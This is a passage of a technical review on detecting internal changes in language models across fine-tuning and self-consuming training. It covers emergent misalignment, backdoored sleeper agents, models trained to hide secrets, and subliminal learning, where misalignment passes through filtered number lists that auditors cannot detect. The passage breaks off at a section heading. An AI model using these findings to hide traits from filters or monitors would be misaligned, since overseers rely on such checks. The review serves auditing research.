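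However, Wang and colleagues already knew how their models misbehaved and used test questions that triggered the behaviour. When they ranked latents on the fine-tuning data alone, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. An auditor without test questions would have had to notice them in that list. Wang and colleagues do not know how well the steering step would work without a known behaviour to measure.

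Further fine-tuning also reversed the misalignment quickly. Training the insecure-code model on secure code for 35 steps reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and training it on correct health advice instead for 35 steps reduced the score to 0.5%. But the model trained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so training on an unrelated subject may mainly suppress the broad misalignment.

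Other groups have found similar features in open-weight models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four such models before and after fine-tuning. Features for deception, sarcasm and jailbreak personas became stronger, while features for safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. Steering an aligned model with a single feature made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned. The team also searched a million pretraining documents for text linked to these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

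Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a direction without an SAE, by taking the average difference between a misaligned model's activations for misaligned and aligned answers. According to Nadaf, the directions from models fine-tuned on different bad data had cosine similarities above 0.8 in all but four layers. Two random directions in a 5,120-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.014. Removing the direction at every layer of one model reduced its misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%, and removing the same direction from two other models reduced theirs by 90% and 78%. But all these models were fine-tuned from one checkpoint, so they started with the same internal coordinates.

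A direction found in a misaligned model could have been created by the fine-tuning, so Nadaf looked for one in the original Qwen model first. Nadaf ran the model on the same answers after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and again after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in activation defined a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, and these subspaces overlapped strongly. Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while projecting the shared subspace out of its activations. This reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. When Nadaf added the shared subspace to the original model, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned.

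This is good evidence that fine-tuning used something already in the model, though it comes from one model and one researcher. It is less clear what fine-tuning used, because the projection also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad advice. Nadaf may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent any bad character. Removing the subspace only after fine-tuning had finished eliminated about a third of the misalignment, which suggests that the behaviour, once formed, may not depend on that subspace alone.

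Researchers disagree about the explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes the effect to the erosion of safe behaviour. If a model relies on the same few directions to behave safely in every domain, fine-tuning that suppresses them in one domain suppresses them everywhere. Vetter and colleagues found some features growing and others shrinking, so growth and erosion may both be part of the explanation. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) suggests that narrow datasets lack the variety a model would need to learn when not to apply the trained behaviour. Minegishi and colleagues (2026) explain the spread as spillover between features that lie close together in superposition, which doesn't require a persona. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that even when different fine-tunes share a direction, they could produce it through different attention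 heads or neurons.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, start with a trait that someone has named, such as malice, sycophancy or a tendency to make things up. A language model writes pairs of instructions, one asking for the trait and one asking for its opposite, and a set of questions likely to reveal it. The researchers collect answers under both instructions, check with a second model that the trait really is present or absent, and average the activations over each group of answers. The persona vector is the difference:

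v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

To follow a fine-tune, they run the old and new models on the same questions and measure how far the average activation ā has moved along v:

shift = (ā_new − ā_old) · v / ‖v‖

Suppose v is (3, 4), which has length 5, and fine-tuning moves the average activation by (1.2, 1.6). The dot product of the two is 10, so the shift along v is 10/5 = 2. If fine-tuning moves the average activation by (1.6, −1.2) instead, it has changed just as much, but the shift along v is zero. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that models with a larger shift along a persona vector tended to show more of that trait.

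They could also estimate the shift before training. For each question in a proposed dataset, they compare the activation for the dataset's answer with the activation for the answer the model would have given by itself:

P = average of (a_dataset − a_own) · v / ‖v‖

The model's own answers serve as a baseline because some questions move activations along v whatever the answer is. In a dataset about crime, the answers might have an average projection of 3.0 on the malice vector, and the model's own answers to the same questions 2.9, so P is only 0.1. If the averages for a medical dataset are 3.1 and 0.6, P is 2.5, and training on that dataset would probably make the model more malicious. In the simplest form of recursive training, the model trains on its own unselected answers, so P is zero on average. It can be larger only if the answers are selected in some way, such as by a grader's preferences.

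Nadaf lists several limits that Chen, Arditi and colleagues acknowledge. When they used persona vectors to monitor responses to different prompts, much of the correlation came from differences between types of prompt, and it was weaker among prompts of the same type. Undesirable traits tended to move together, so a shift along the malice vector may not be specific to malice. Steering against a trait at one layer did not always prevent the model from acquiring it.

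Their preventive method instead adds the unwanted vector during training, so that training changes the weights less in that direction, and removes it when the model is in use. When Drake and Eberstadt (2026) steered a 7-billion-parameter model away from an unwanted direction during training, misalignment rose from 24% to 51%, though they had only one run per condition.

Persona vectors may remain usable for some time as a model changes. Nadaf, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) extracted them from an early pretraining checkpoint and could still steer the finished model with them, although the early and final directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. This result is about steering, and a vector that overlaps so little with the current direction could be much less accurate for measurement.

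The main limitation is that somebody has to name the trait. The movement of (1.6, −1.2) in the example could be an important change, but a researcher with only the malice vector would miss it.

### Searching for changes nobody has named

The frozen SAE that Wang and colleagues used doesn't require a list of traits, but its directions all come from the model before fine-tuning. If fine-tuning creates a feature in a direction outside the SAE's dictionary, the SAE will either fail to reconstruct it or spread it over several unrelated latents. Wang and colleagues expected a short fine-tune to leave most representations intact, and they suggest that longer training may require other tools.

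Bricken and colleagues (2024) start with an SAE for the original model and train it further on the original model's activations for the fine-tuning text, on the fine-tuned model's activations, or on both in sequence. Each latent keeps its number, as in SAE-Track, so they can rank latents by how much they have changed. Training in stages also helps distinguish changes caused by the text from changes caused by the model. If a latent changes while the SAE is training on the original model's activations for the fine-tuning text, the text must be responsible, because the model is still the same. They applied the method to "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. However, the dictionary has a fixed size, so a new feature can enter only by taking over an existing latent, which then looks like an old feature that has moved.

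A crosscoder, with its shared list of latents and a separate direction for each model, should avoid this. Researchers compare the lengths of a latent's two directions:

R = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_old‖ + ‖d_new‖)

An R near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and an R near 1 suggests that only the fine-tuned model has it. But Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed that the usual L1 sparsity penalty can push R to 1 for features that both models have, in two ways they call complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

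Shrinkage affects features that are weak in the old model. Suppose a feature contributes a vector of length 0.2 to the old model's activation and one of length 1 to the new model's, and the penalty is 0.5 per unit of length. Representing the feature fully in the old model would add 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 to the loss, while leaving it out adds only the squared error, 0.2² = 0.04. Training therefore sets the old direction to zero. In the new model the best length is 0.75, so R is 1. The feature became five times as strong, but in the crosscoder it looks entirely new.

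Decoupling affects features that are equally strong in both models. One shared latent with strength 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1. Two separate latents, one for each model, have the same total penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. If the feature sometimes activates on different text in the two models, two latents fit better. With two latents, the list contains one feature that seems to have disappeared and another that seems to have appeared.

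Minder, Dumas and colleagues check for both errors with a method called latent scaling. They take the direction of a supposedly new latent and measure how much of it is present in each model's activations after subtracting what the other latents explain. If e is the remaining activation and f the latent's strength, they choose the number β that minimises

Σ ‖e − β f d_new‖²

over many tokens. In the shrinkage example, β is 0.2/0.75 ≈ 0.27 for the old model and 1/0.75 ≈ 1.33 for the new one. The ratio is 0.2, which recovers the feature's true relative strength. For a feature that really is new, the ratio would be close to zero. A decoupled feature would escape this test, because the other latents include its twin and already explain it. The researchers therefore make a similar comparison on the crosscoder's reconstructions, where the twin's contribution shows up.

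They replace the penalty with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the strongest latent activations across a whole batch. With a budget of 200 per token and a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 200,000 strongest and sets the rest to zero. The loss no longer penalizes longer directions, which removes the pressure to shrink the weaker one. BatchTopK also discourages decoupling, because splitting a shared feature now uses two places in the budget instead of one.

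These errors affect how to read earlier comparisons. In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained an L1 crosscoder on a Llama model and a version fine-tuned to reason step by step, to learn what makes the reasoning model write "wait", which often precedes a correction. Many of the 50 features that most promoted the word, and of the 50 that most suppressed it, existed in both models. Some, especially among those that suppressed it, seemed to exist only in the reasoning model. Troitskii and colleagues advise caution about that classification because of the work by Minder, Dumas and colleagues.

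### Dictionaries with space for differences

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder is also biased towards features that both models use often, over rare ones found in only one model. It has a limited number of active latents, and representing a common feature does more to reduce the total error. Suppose a common feature is active on one token in ten and representing it reduces the squared error by 1 each time, for an average reduction of 0.1 per token. A feature from a narrow fine-tune might be active on one token in 10,000 and reduce the error by 0.25 each time, for an average of 0.000025. Representing the common feature would then reduce the average error 4,000 times as much, even if the rare one controls the behaviour a safety team cares about.

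*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces a dedicated feature crosscoder (DFC), in which some latents can reconstruct only model A's activations, some only model B's, and the rest both. In tests on artificial data with known features, the DFC found more of the features exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, mainly when the dictionary had too few latents to represent every feature. It usually also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety audits because later tests can rule out false positives but cannot recover features the crosscoder missed.

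They used DFCs to compare models with different architectures, which may be necessary when one model is trained on text from another. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Without steering, Qwen refused to answer a question about Tiananmen Square. Adding the latent's direction made it write something close to propaganda, and subtracting the direction made it answer more truthfully. In another comparison, they found a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference they had not known to look for.

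Jiralerspong and Bricken also used the shared part of the dictionary to translate a persona vector for sycophancy from Llama to Qwen. They found the shared latents whose Llama directions were most similar to Llama's sycophancy vector, then averaged the same latents' Qwen directions, weighting closer matches more heavily. The resulting vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. No single latent would have been enough, as the best match among 131,072 had a similarity of only 0.38. If this works for other pairs of models, developers could carry a direction over to a successor that shares no coordinates with the old model. They would still have to test the translated direction's accuracy as a probe.

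Results varied across five DFCs with different partition sizes or random seeds. The Communist Party latent appeared in all five, a Llama latent for American exceptionalism in four, and latents for narrower Chinese political positions in two or three. Most of the supposedly exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Jiralerspong and Bricken stress that "exclusive" applies to the representation, so Llama may have learned Communist Party positions well without having a matching direction for them. In preliminary trials, the method had trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tune, the comparison that successive rounds of training would require most often.

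Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, designed a crosscoder for that case. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for latents that may differ between the models, and add a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations:

L_Δ = ‖(a_new − a_old) − (D_new − D_old) f‖²

In this term they set the strengths of all shared latents to zero, so only the other latents can explain the difference. A small change then doesn't have to compete with what the models have in common. To make differences easier to find, they also have each model answer 100,000 general prompts and then run both models on all the answers. The method does not need the fine-tuning data.

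Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models that other researchers had fine-tuned to have a false belief, hide a secret word, give bad advice or prefer cats. For each model, they took the three latents with the highest R, steered with each one and read the text that activated it most. In each of the ten models, at least one of these latents matched the trained behaviour. Standard BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded for four models, and an earlier design with designated shared latents succeeded for six. In a comparison of two identical copies of a model, R stayed between 0.492 and 0.506 for every latent, so the method does not seem to produce false differences.

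In the misaligned models, one latent controlled harmful advice and another controlled refusals. The evidence was weakest for the model that had learned to prefer cats from number sequences with no evident connection to animals. Steering that model on general prompts had weak and inconsistent effects. The Activation Difference Lens, in which an AI agent studies raw activation differences without a dictionary, did better on that model and about as well on the others.

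### Added, moved or switched on

Even a well-designed crosscoder cannot always show whether a feature is new. Suppose a feature activates on the same text in both models, but its direction is (1, 0) in the old model and (0, 1) in the new one. A crosscoder can correctly represent this as one latent with a different direction in each model. It can also use two latents, one exclusive to each model. Both options reconstruct every activation perfectly. BatchTopK favours the single latent when few latents can be active, but an L1 penalty is the same for both options, and a DFC reserves space for single-model latents like these two.

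Researchers can learn more by intervening, for example by adding the old direction, (1, 0), to the new model. If that no longer has any effect, but adding (0, 1) has the effect the old direction used to have, the feature has probably moved. If both directions have that effect, the new one may be an addition. Researchers can also remove the new direction and see whether the behaviour disappears. Until a latent has passed tests like these, its label as "new" is a hypothesis. In one of Kassem and colleagues' misaligned models, one of the three highest-ranked latents had no measurable effect on misalignment.

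They also steered the original models with latents that had looked specific to the fine-tuned ones, and the original models gave harmful advice or endorsed the false beliefs. This suggests that the later layers of the original models could already respond to these directions, and that fine-tuning may have made the directions active. That interpretation is more convincing for harmful advice than for the false beliefs. For example, one fine-tuned model had learned the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F for cakes. The original model normally rejected this claim, but a direction that strongly promoted words about baking and 450 degrees might have made it agree even if it had no such belief before.

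Other research also suggests that fine-tuning mostly reuses what a model already has. Prakash and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. They found that the model used the same circuit before and after fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning improved the circuit's existing parts. Jain and colleagues (2024) trained small models on artificial tasks and found that fine-tuning usually added a thin "wrapper" around existing abilities. Abilities that seemed lost could return after a little more training. Wang and colleagues cite work by Engels and colleagues (2025) in which adding one fixed vector at a single layer reproduced most of a fine-tune's effect. The shared "wait" features that Troitskii and colleagues found also fit this pattern.

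If a round of fine-tuning mainly changes how active the existing features are, a probe trained on the previous version has a good chance of still working. But many of the fine-tunes in these studies were short, and several used low-rank adapters (small added matrices that restrict how the weights can change), so there was little opportunity for new features to form. Seeing a model reuse its features in one such round is therefore weak evidence about what would happen over a long series of rounds, or in a single round of reinforcement learning that uses far more computation.

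## Experiments on what models inherit from their predecessors' output

In most experiments on chains of models, researchers measure the text each model writes, its loss on held-out data, or its answers to a set of questions, but not its activations. These measurements are the most direct evidence that recursive training changes models. In one series of experiments, a trait passed from model to model through data that seemed unrelated to it.

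### Model collapse in the simplest case

The simplest chain of models contains no neural network. Draw n numbers from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance s², fit a new normal distribution to them, draw n numbers from the fit, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood fit uses the sample mean m and the average squared distance from it:

v = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)²

The sample mean sits closer to the sample than the true mean does, so v is slightly too small on average. Rewriting the sum in terms of μ gives the size of the error:

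Σ (xᵢ − m)² = Σ (xᵢ − μ)² − n(m − μ)²

The first term on the right averages ns². The second averages s², because the mean of n numbers has variance s²/n. Dividing the difference by n gives

E[v] = (1 − 1/n) s²

Each generation samples from the previous fit, so the expected variance shrinks by the same factor every time. With 100 samples per generation, 99% of it remains after one generation and about 37% after 100 generations.

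Suppose the numbers are heights with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. After 100 generations, the expected variance has fallen from 100 to about 37, a standard deviation of about 6 cm. If the mean stayed at 170 cm, the share of heights above 190 cm would fall from about 1 in 44 to about 1 in 2,100. But the mean also takes a small random step each generation. Its expected squared displacement equals the lost variance, here 63, so it has typically moved by about 8 cm. A hundred separate chains would therefore all narrow, but around different means that we can't predict.

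Dividing by n − 1 instead of n makes the variance estimate correct on average, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but a factor of 0.5 followed by one of 1.5 leaves 75% of the original variance. The variance shrinks in most chains of models, and the few chains where it grows keep the average from falling.

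Rare cases disappear first. A sample of M items misses a category of probability q with probability (1 − q)^M. With 1,000 items, a category that makes up 1% of the data is almost certain to appear, while one that makes up 0.1% is missing 37% of the time. If the next model copies the sample's frequencies, it gives the missing category a probability of zero, and the category cannot return. If every model in the chain does this, eventually only one category remains. Each category's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data.

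Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early model collapse. In late collapse, the model's output has little in common with the original data and often varies much less. Neural networks add two sources of error beyond sampling. A network may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may fail to find the best fit that the network could represent.

### Replacing data or adding to them

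In their language-model experiment, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. They fine-tuned the next generation on this generated text, which was the same size as the original dataset. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on real articles. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens.

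Fine-tuning on the real articles reduced perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations trained only on generated text lost 20 to 28 points of that improvement. By the ninth generation, the model continued a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the real data in every generation, performance got only slightly worse. However, these models also trained for ten epochs instead of five, so the real data may not be the only reason they did better.

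Later models generated a larger share of passages that the first model would have given a high probability, as one would expect from a narrowing distribution, but they also generated some that it would almost never have produced. Penalising repetition did not help, and roughly doubled the perplexity.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested the assumption that each generation's data replace the previous data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. In the replacement chain, the next model trained only on the new stories, while in the accumulating chain it trained on the original stories plus those of all previous generations. The table gives the loss on held-out stories. The "larger replacement" column is a control that used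 only synthetic stories, but as many as in the accumulating chain.

| Model | First model | Fourth, replaced | Fourth, larger replacement | Fourth, accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 126 million parameters | 1.71 | 2.23 | not tested | 1.59 |

By the tenth generation, the smaller model's loss under replacement had reached 2.91. In the control, extra synthetic text slowed the decline but didn't stop it, so the accumulating chain must have stayed stable partly because it kept the original stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these "real" stories, so although the experiment is a fair test of the training loop, it is weak evidence of how much variety human writing would lose.

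A linear model explains the difference. Suppose each generation fits d coefficients to T examples, and its outputs contain random noise with variance σ². The first fit has an expected error of

c = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If new data replace old data, every generation adds another c, so the error after n generations is nc. If the data accumulate, the noise from generation i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the training set, and its effect on the squared error shrinks by 1/i²:

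error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

The sum of the 1/i² terms never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. With ten coefficients, 111 examples and σ² = 1, c is 0.1. After 100 generations, the error is 10 under replacement and 0.16 under accumulation. In the control with growing but entirely synthetic data, the terms are 1/i instead of 1/i². The error there is about 0.52 after 100 generations and still rising.

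The two papers agree about what happens when developers discard the real data, and the 10% experiment already pointed towards the second result. They differ mainly over which setup is closer to how future models will be trained. Shumailov and colleagues consider a web in which models write much of the text. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues argue that nobody deletes all the old data before training a new model. Meta, for instance, trained successive Llama models on 1.4 trillion, 2 trillion and 15 trillion tokens. Schaeffer also helped lead the accumulation experiments, so the paper is not an independent assessment of them.

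Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues annotated 28 papers and found eight meanings, including any increase in error, an error that grows without limit, vanishing variance and the loss of rare cases. One image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who had trained it called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence against collapse. The mathematical result of Shumailov and colleagues combines two effects. The mean wanders, which makes the expected distance from the original distribution grow without limit, while the variance shrinks.

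Losses can also occur when the average error is bounded. In the linear model, the bound allows up to 64% more error than the first generation had, and it doesn't guarantee that rare cases survive. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the loss of rare cases a real threat. Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw such a loss in variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from that list. To generate a new face, the network starts from a random list. After several generations with accumulated data, the generated faces seldom had glasses or hats, but the network could still rebuild both accurately from a real photograph, so it still had a way to represent them. The researchers suspect that these details took up a smaller part of the space from which the random lists are drawn than they had before.

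### Selecting the output

Neither of these experiments selected the generated text for quality, though developers commonly do. The effect of selection depends on the rule used. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution and a filter removes the 5% of samples furthest from the mean because they look odd. The remaining samples have 76% of the original variance. If each new model fits a normal distribution with exactly the mean and variance of the filtered data, and the same filter is applied to its output, only about 6% of the variance is left after ten generations, even with unlimited samples.

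Generation settings can have a similar effect. A low temperature makes a model choose its most probable tokens more often. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues lowered it from 1 to 0.3, the small model's fourth-generation loss under replacement rose from 2.39 to 5.82. With accumulated data the loss was 1.75, so keeping the original stories protected the model even at the lower temperature. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and may have worsened their results for the same reason.

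A verifier, such as a program that runs the model's code, can improve the data because it adds information that the model did not supply. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai et al., 2026), a study of internal change over several generations, lists filtering and verification among the proposed remedies for collapse. But removing errors does not preserve variety. If a model solves one kind of problem in 90% of attempts and another in 1%, and attempts both equally often, the verified dataset will contain about 90 solutions of the first kind for every one of the second. The next model is then trained on very few solutions to the harder problems unless the developer rebalances the data.

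The loss curves from unselected text are therefore weak evidence about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker determines what the model learns from. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave human filtering to future work.

### The effect of the original data

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, asked whether some kinds of human writing withstand recursive training better than others. They fine-tuned a model on 8,000 human texts, had it write new ones, and added these to a growing pool along with fresh human texts. Each later generation started from a fresh base model, chosen from four with one to two billion parameters, and trained on 4,000 texts from the pool, so only text passed from one generation to the next. After 20 generations, they measured how varied the generated texts were in meaning and had a larger language model grade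 their quality.

On one set of tweets, hardly anything changed when a sixteenth of the newly added text was synthetic. The losses grew at an eighth and a quarter, then levelled off once half or more was synthetic. The pattern differed on other datasets. One collection of Reddit posts lost both quality and variety, another lost little of either, and Wikipedia text degraded most at intermediate proportions.

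To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided four datasets into 800 clusters of similar texts and ran two chains on each, with an eighth or a quarter of the new text synthetic. They then tested which of six properties of the human text predicted the losses. Varied vocabulary was the most consistent predictor of greater loss, with a significant effect in 11 of 18 regressions. Higher quality and more varied meaning tended to go with smaller losses. These are correlations, and clusters with a rich vocabulary may differ in other ways, but they suggest that two developers could run the same loop and get different results because they started with different text.

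Kovač and colleagues also trained chains on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia text together. Only three of the 21 significant effects linked the properties of one source to changes in another. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of the 72 possible links between sources would look significant by chance, so the data show little sign of spillover. The researchers take this as support for the idea that models represent the three domains separately. But they measured only text, not internal representations, and they gave the model a different instruction for each domain. A shared representation expressed in three ways could give the same result. Training on one subject does sometimes affect others, as in emergent misalignment, where training on bad advice about cars changes a model's answers about money.

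In a last experiment, they varied the political balance of tweets by United States senators. Extreme tweets gave way to neutral ones over the generations. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing datasets both produced more moderate output, a moderately left-wing dataset moved further left, and a moderately right-wing one crossed to the left. These results would fit a pull towards a single point somewhat left of centre. In the normal-distribution example, each chain drifted in a random direction, but here every generation began with a fresh base model, and the tendencies of those base models may have pushed all the chains towards the same point.

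### Models trained on one another's output

Web text comes from many models, so a new model may learn from its competitors' output as well as its predecessor's. In *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) fine-tuned three copies of OPT-350M on different private datasets, two of science questions and one of school mathematics. In each of 15 generations, all three models added written answers to a common pool. Each model then continued training on a mixture of this pool, its own private data and public text from books.

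Without synthetic data, a model had a loss of about 3 on another model's task, compared with about 2 for the model that specialized in it. When half the training data came from the synthetic pool, the first model's loss also dropped to about 2. The models had learned from private datasets they never saw, and their performance had become more alike. Part of the benefit may have come from the questions, because the researchers took the pool's prompts from the private datasets. A real competitor might publish its model's answers without revealing what its training questions looked like.

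Vu and colleagues' theory of linear models predicts this mixed outcome. Moderate amounts of shared synthetic data can help every model by supplying what its own data lack. The error can settle at a fixed level if developers keep reusing some of the original data, but it grows with each generation if they train only on synthetic data, as it does under replacement. Models that perform more similarly do not necessarily have more similar internals. But these three models began with the same weights, and another series of experiments suggests that shared starting weights affect what a model can learn from another's output.

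### Subliminal learning

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the original model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining examples. The student, GPT-4.1 nano, named the owl as its favourite animal in 12% of answers before training and in more than 60% afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction showed no such increase.

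Misalignment, a more worrying trait, also passed from teacher to student. The researchers used a teacher that was broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the remaining numbers still gave misaligned answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers. Language models could not reliably detect the traits in the data when asked to. A model that saw the number lists in its prompt, instead of training on them, did not pick up the trait.

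Transmission usually failed when teacher and student came from different base models. For example, GPT-4.1 nano did not learn the preference from numbers generated by a Qwen teacher. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which could pass on a preference to each other and which, according to OpenAI, started from the same weights. These failures are evidence against the numbers containing a hidden message about owls, because any capable student should have been able to learn it.

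Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why the starting weights matter. Let teacher and student both start at weights θ, and let the teacher take a small step Δ that makes it like owls more. The student then trains to match the teacher's outputs on some set of inputs, which may have nothing to do with owls. If J is the matrix that describes how the outputs on those inputs respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs have changed by about JΔ. With a squared-error loss and a learning rate η, the student's first step is

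step = η JᵀJΔ

Its dot product with the teacher's step is

Δ · step = η ‖JΔ‖²

Because a squared length cannot be negative, to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher, and it moves towards the teacher whenever the teacher's step has changed the outputs on these inputs. If Δ was a gradient step on the teacher's objective, the student's step also lowers the loss for that objective.

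A model with two weights can show this. Its liking for owls is w₁, the number it writes is w₁ + w₂, and both weights start at zero. Training the teacher to like owls moves its weights to (1, 0), so it now writes 1. A student that starts at zero and learns to write 1 moves equally along both weights and ends at (0.5, 0.5), so it acquires half the teacher's liking for owls even though it was trained only on the number. If the student's number is instead w₂ − w₁, learning to write 1 moves its weights from zero to (−0.5, 0.5), and it likes owls less than before. In a neural network, the starting weights largely determine how training on one output changes another.

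The theorem covers one small training step in which the student matches the teacher's full output. The student language models trained for many steps and only on tokens the teacher generated, so the theorem makes the result less surprising but does not guarantee it. Cloud and colleagues also tested the idea on a small classifier of handwritten digits. They gave it three extra, meaningless outputs, trained a teacher on digits, and trained a student to copy only the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised more than half of real digits, provided that it had started from the same initial weights as the teacher.

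Passing on only text is therefore a weaker barrier to inheriting traits than it seems. Developers often fine-tune the same base model for each new version, using text from the last one. This meets the condition for subliminal learning, so a trait could pass to the new version even if a filter removes every mention of it from the text.

### Which tokens carry the trait

Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, looked for the parts of the data that transmit a teacher's preferences to a student. If a teacher that favors owls and one that favors cats continue the same list, they choose the same next token at most positions. The researchers call the tokens at the few positions where the teachers differ, where one might choose 574 and the other 575, divergence tokens. When the researchers excluded these tokens from the student's training loss, most of the transmission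 disappeared, although the student still trained on nearly all the text.

Finding these tokens requires a second teacher with a different bias, so an auditor would need some idea of which bias to compare. A list of forbidden numbers would not help much, because a number may indicate a preference only in some contexts. But small changes, such as paraphrasing the prompts, usually suppressed the effect, which gives developers a possible defence that doesn't depend on knowing the trait. The high rates in the owl experiment may therefore overstate the effect in an ordinary training run, where the data is mixed and repeatedly edited.

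Schrodi and colleagues also found that the early layers matter most, and that fine-tuning a single early layer can be enough for the student to acquire the preference. This narrows down where training changes the model, but doesn't identify which feature changes. The student might strengthen an existing direction for owls or acquire a new path to the same answer. Its favourite animal would be the same either way, so researchers have to examine its activations to tell which happened. Kassem and colleagues tried this on the model that had learned from numbers to prefer cats, but their crosscoder gave only weak evidence.

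## Experiments that measure internal change over several rounds of training

Gupte and colleagues followed two language models through five generations of training on their own output and checked at each generation whether an SAE fitted before this training still worked. As of November 2026, this appears to be the only published study of a language model's internals over three or more rounds of such training. The closest other experiments are on networks that learn a series of different tasks and on programs that learn board games by playing against themselves.

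### Five generations beside a matched control

The two models were Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, an open-weight model from Google. In the synthetic chain, each generation wrote about 5.1 million tokens from an empty prompt, and the next generation started from the same weights and trained only on that text. Gupte and colleagues sampled from each model's full distribution, without lowering the temperature or cutting off unlikely tokens. Each generation went through its training text once, in a little over 300 steps. The chain therefore trained on about 26 million tokens, less than 0.01% of the number used to pretrain Pythia.

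Any further training changes a model's activations, even training on ordinary text. The researchers therefore built a second chain from the same starting model, with the same number of tokens and the same settings, but trained each generation on a new portion of real text. They report each result as the difference between the two chains at the same generation.

In Pythia's control chain, perplexity on held-out real text rose from 23.2 to about 30 over the first few generations and then levelled off. By generation five, the synthetic chain's perplexity was roughly 64, or 2.13 times the control's. Without the control, the comparison would have been with the original model, and the ratio of about 2.75 would have included damage that continued training on real text also caused. Gemma's control improved, and its synthetic chain ended with 1.46 times the control's perplexity. This smaller ratio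 doesn't show that Gemma is more robust, because Gemma trained with a lower learning rate and stored its weights at a lower precision, which can round very small updates to zero.

Gupte and colleagues fitted SAEs to the original models at layer 8 of 12 in Pythia and at layers 5, 12 and 19 in Gemma (early, middle and late). They kept one copy of each SAE frozen for all five generations. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the original SAE for each chain and generation, using the activations of the model under study. They measured reconstruction on the same collection of web text throughout, so any differences came from the models, not the text.

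### The old dictionary fits less and less well

The frozen Pythia SAEs got steadily worse relative to the control. Their squared error rose, they explained less of the variance in the activations, and the number of active latents per token moved further from the control's. This happened with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, and with three SAE designs. The largest dictionary deteriorated most, so fitting a bigger one at the start would not have avoided the problem.

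In Gemma, the early layer's SAE remained about as good as in the control chain, the middle layer's fell moderately behind, and the late layer's fell far behind, by a margin that grew with each generation. Gupte and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly encode the structure of individual tokens, which human and machine text share, while later layers encode meaning and context, which self-consuming training may narrow. They did not test this. Another possible reason is that a late layer receives the changes made in all the layers before it, so small differences can add up.

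Fine-tuning the SAEs removed most of the gap in squared error and explained variance, even in Gemma's late layer. A small gap remained in the number of active latents. A sparse dictionary could therefore still describe the new activations well, but the original dictionary's directions no longer fit them.

### The staleness penalty

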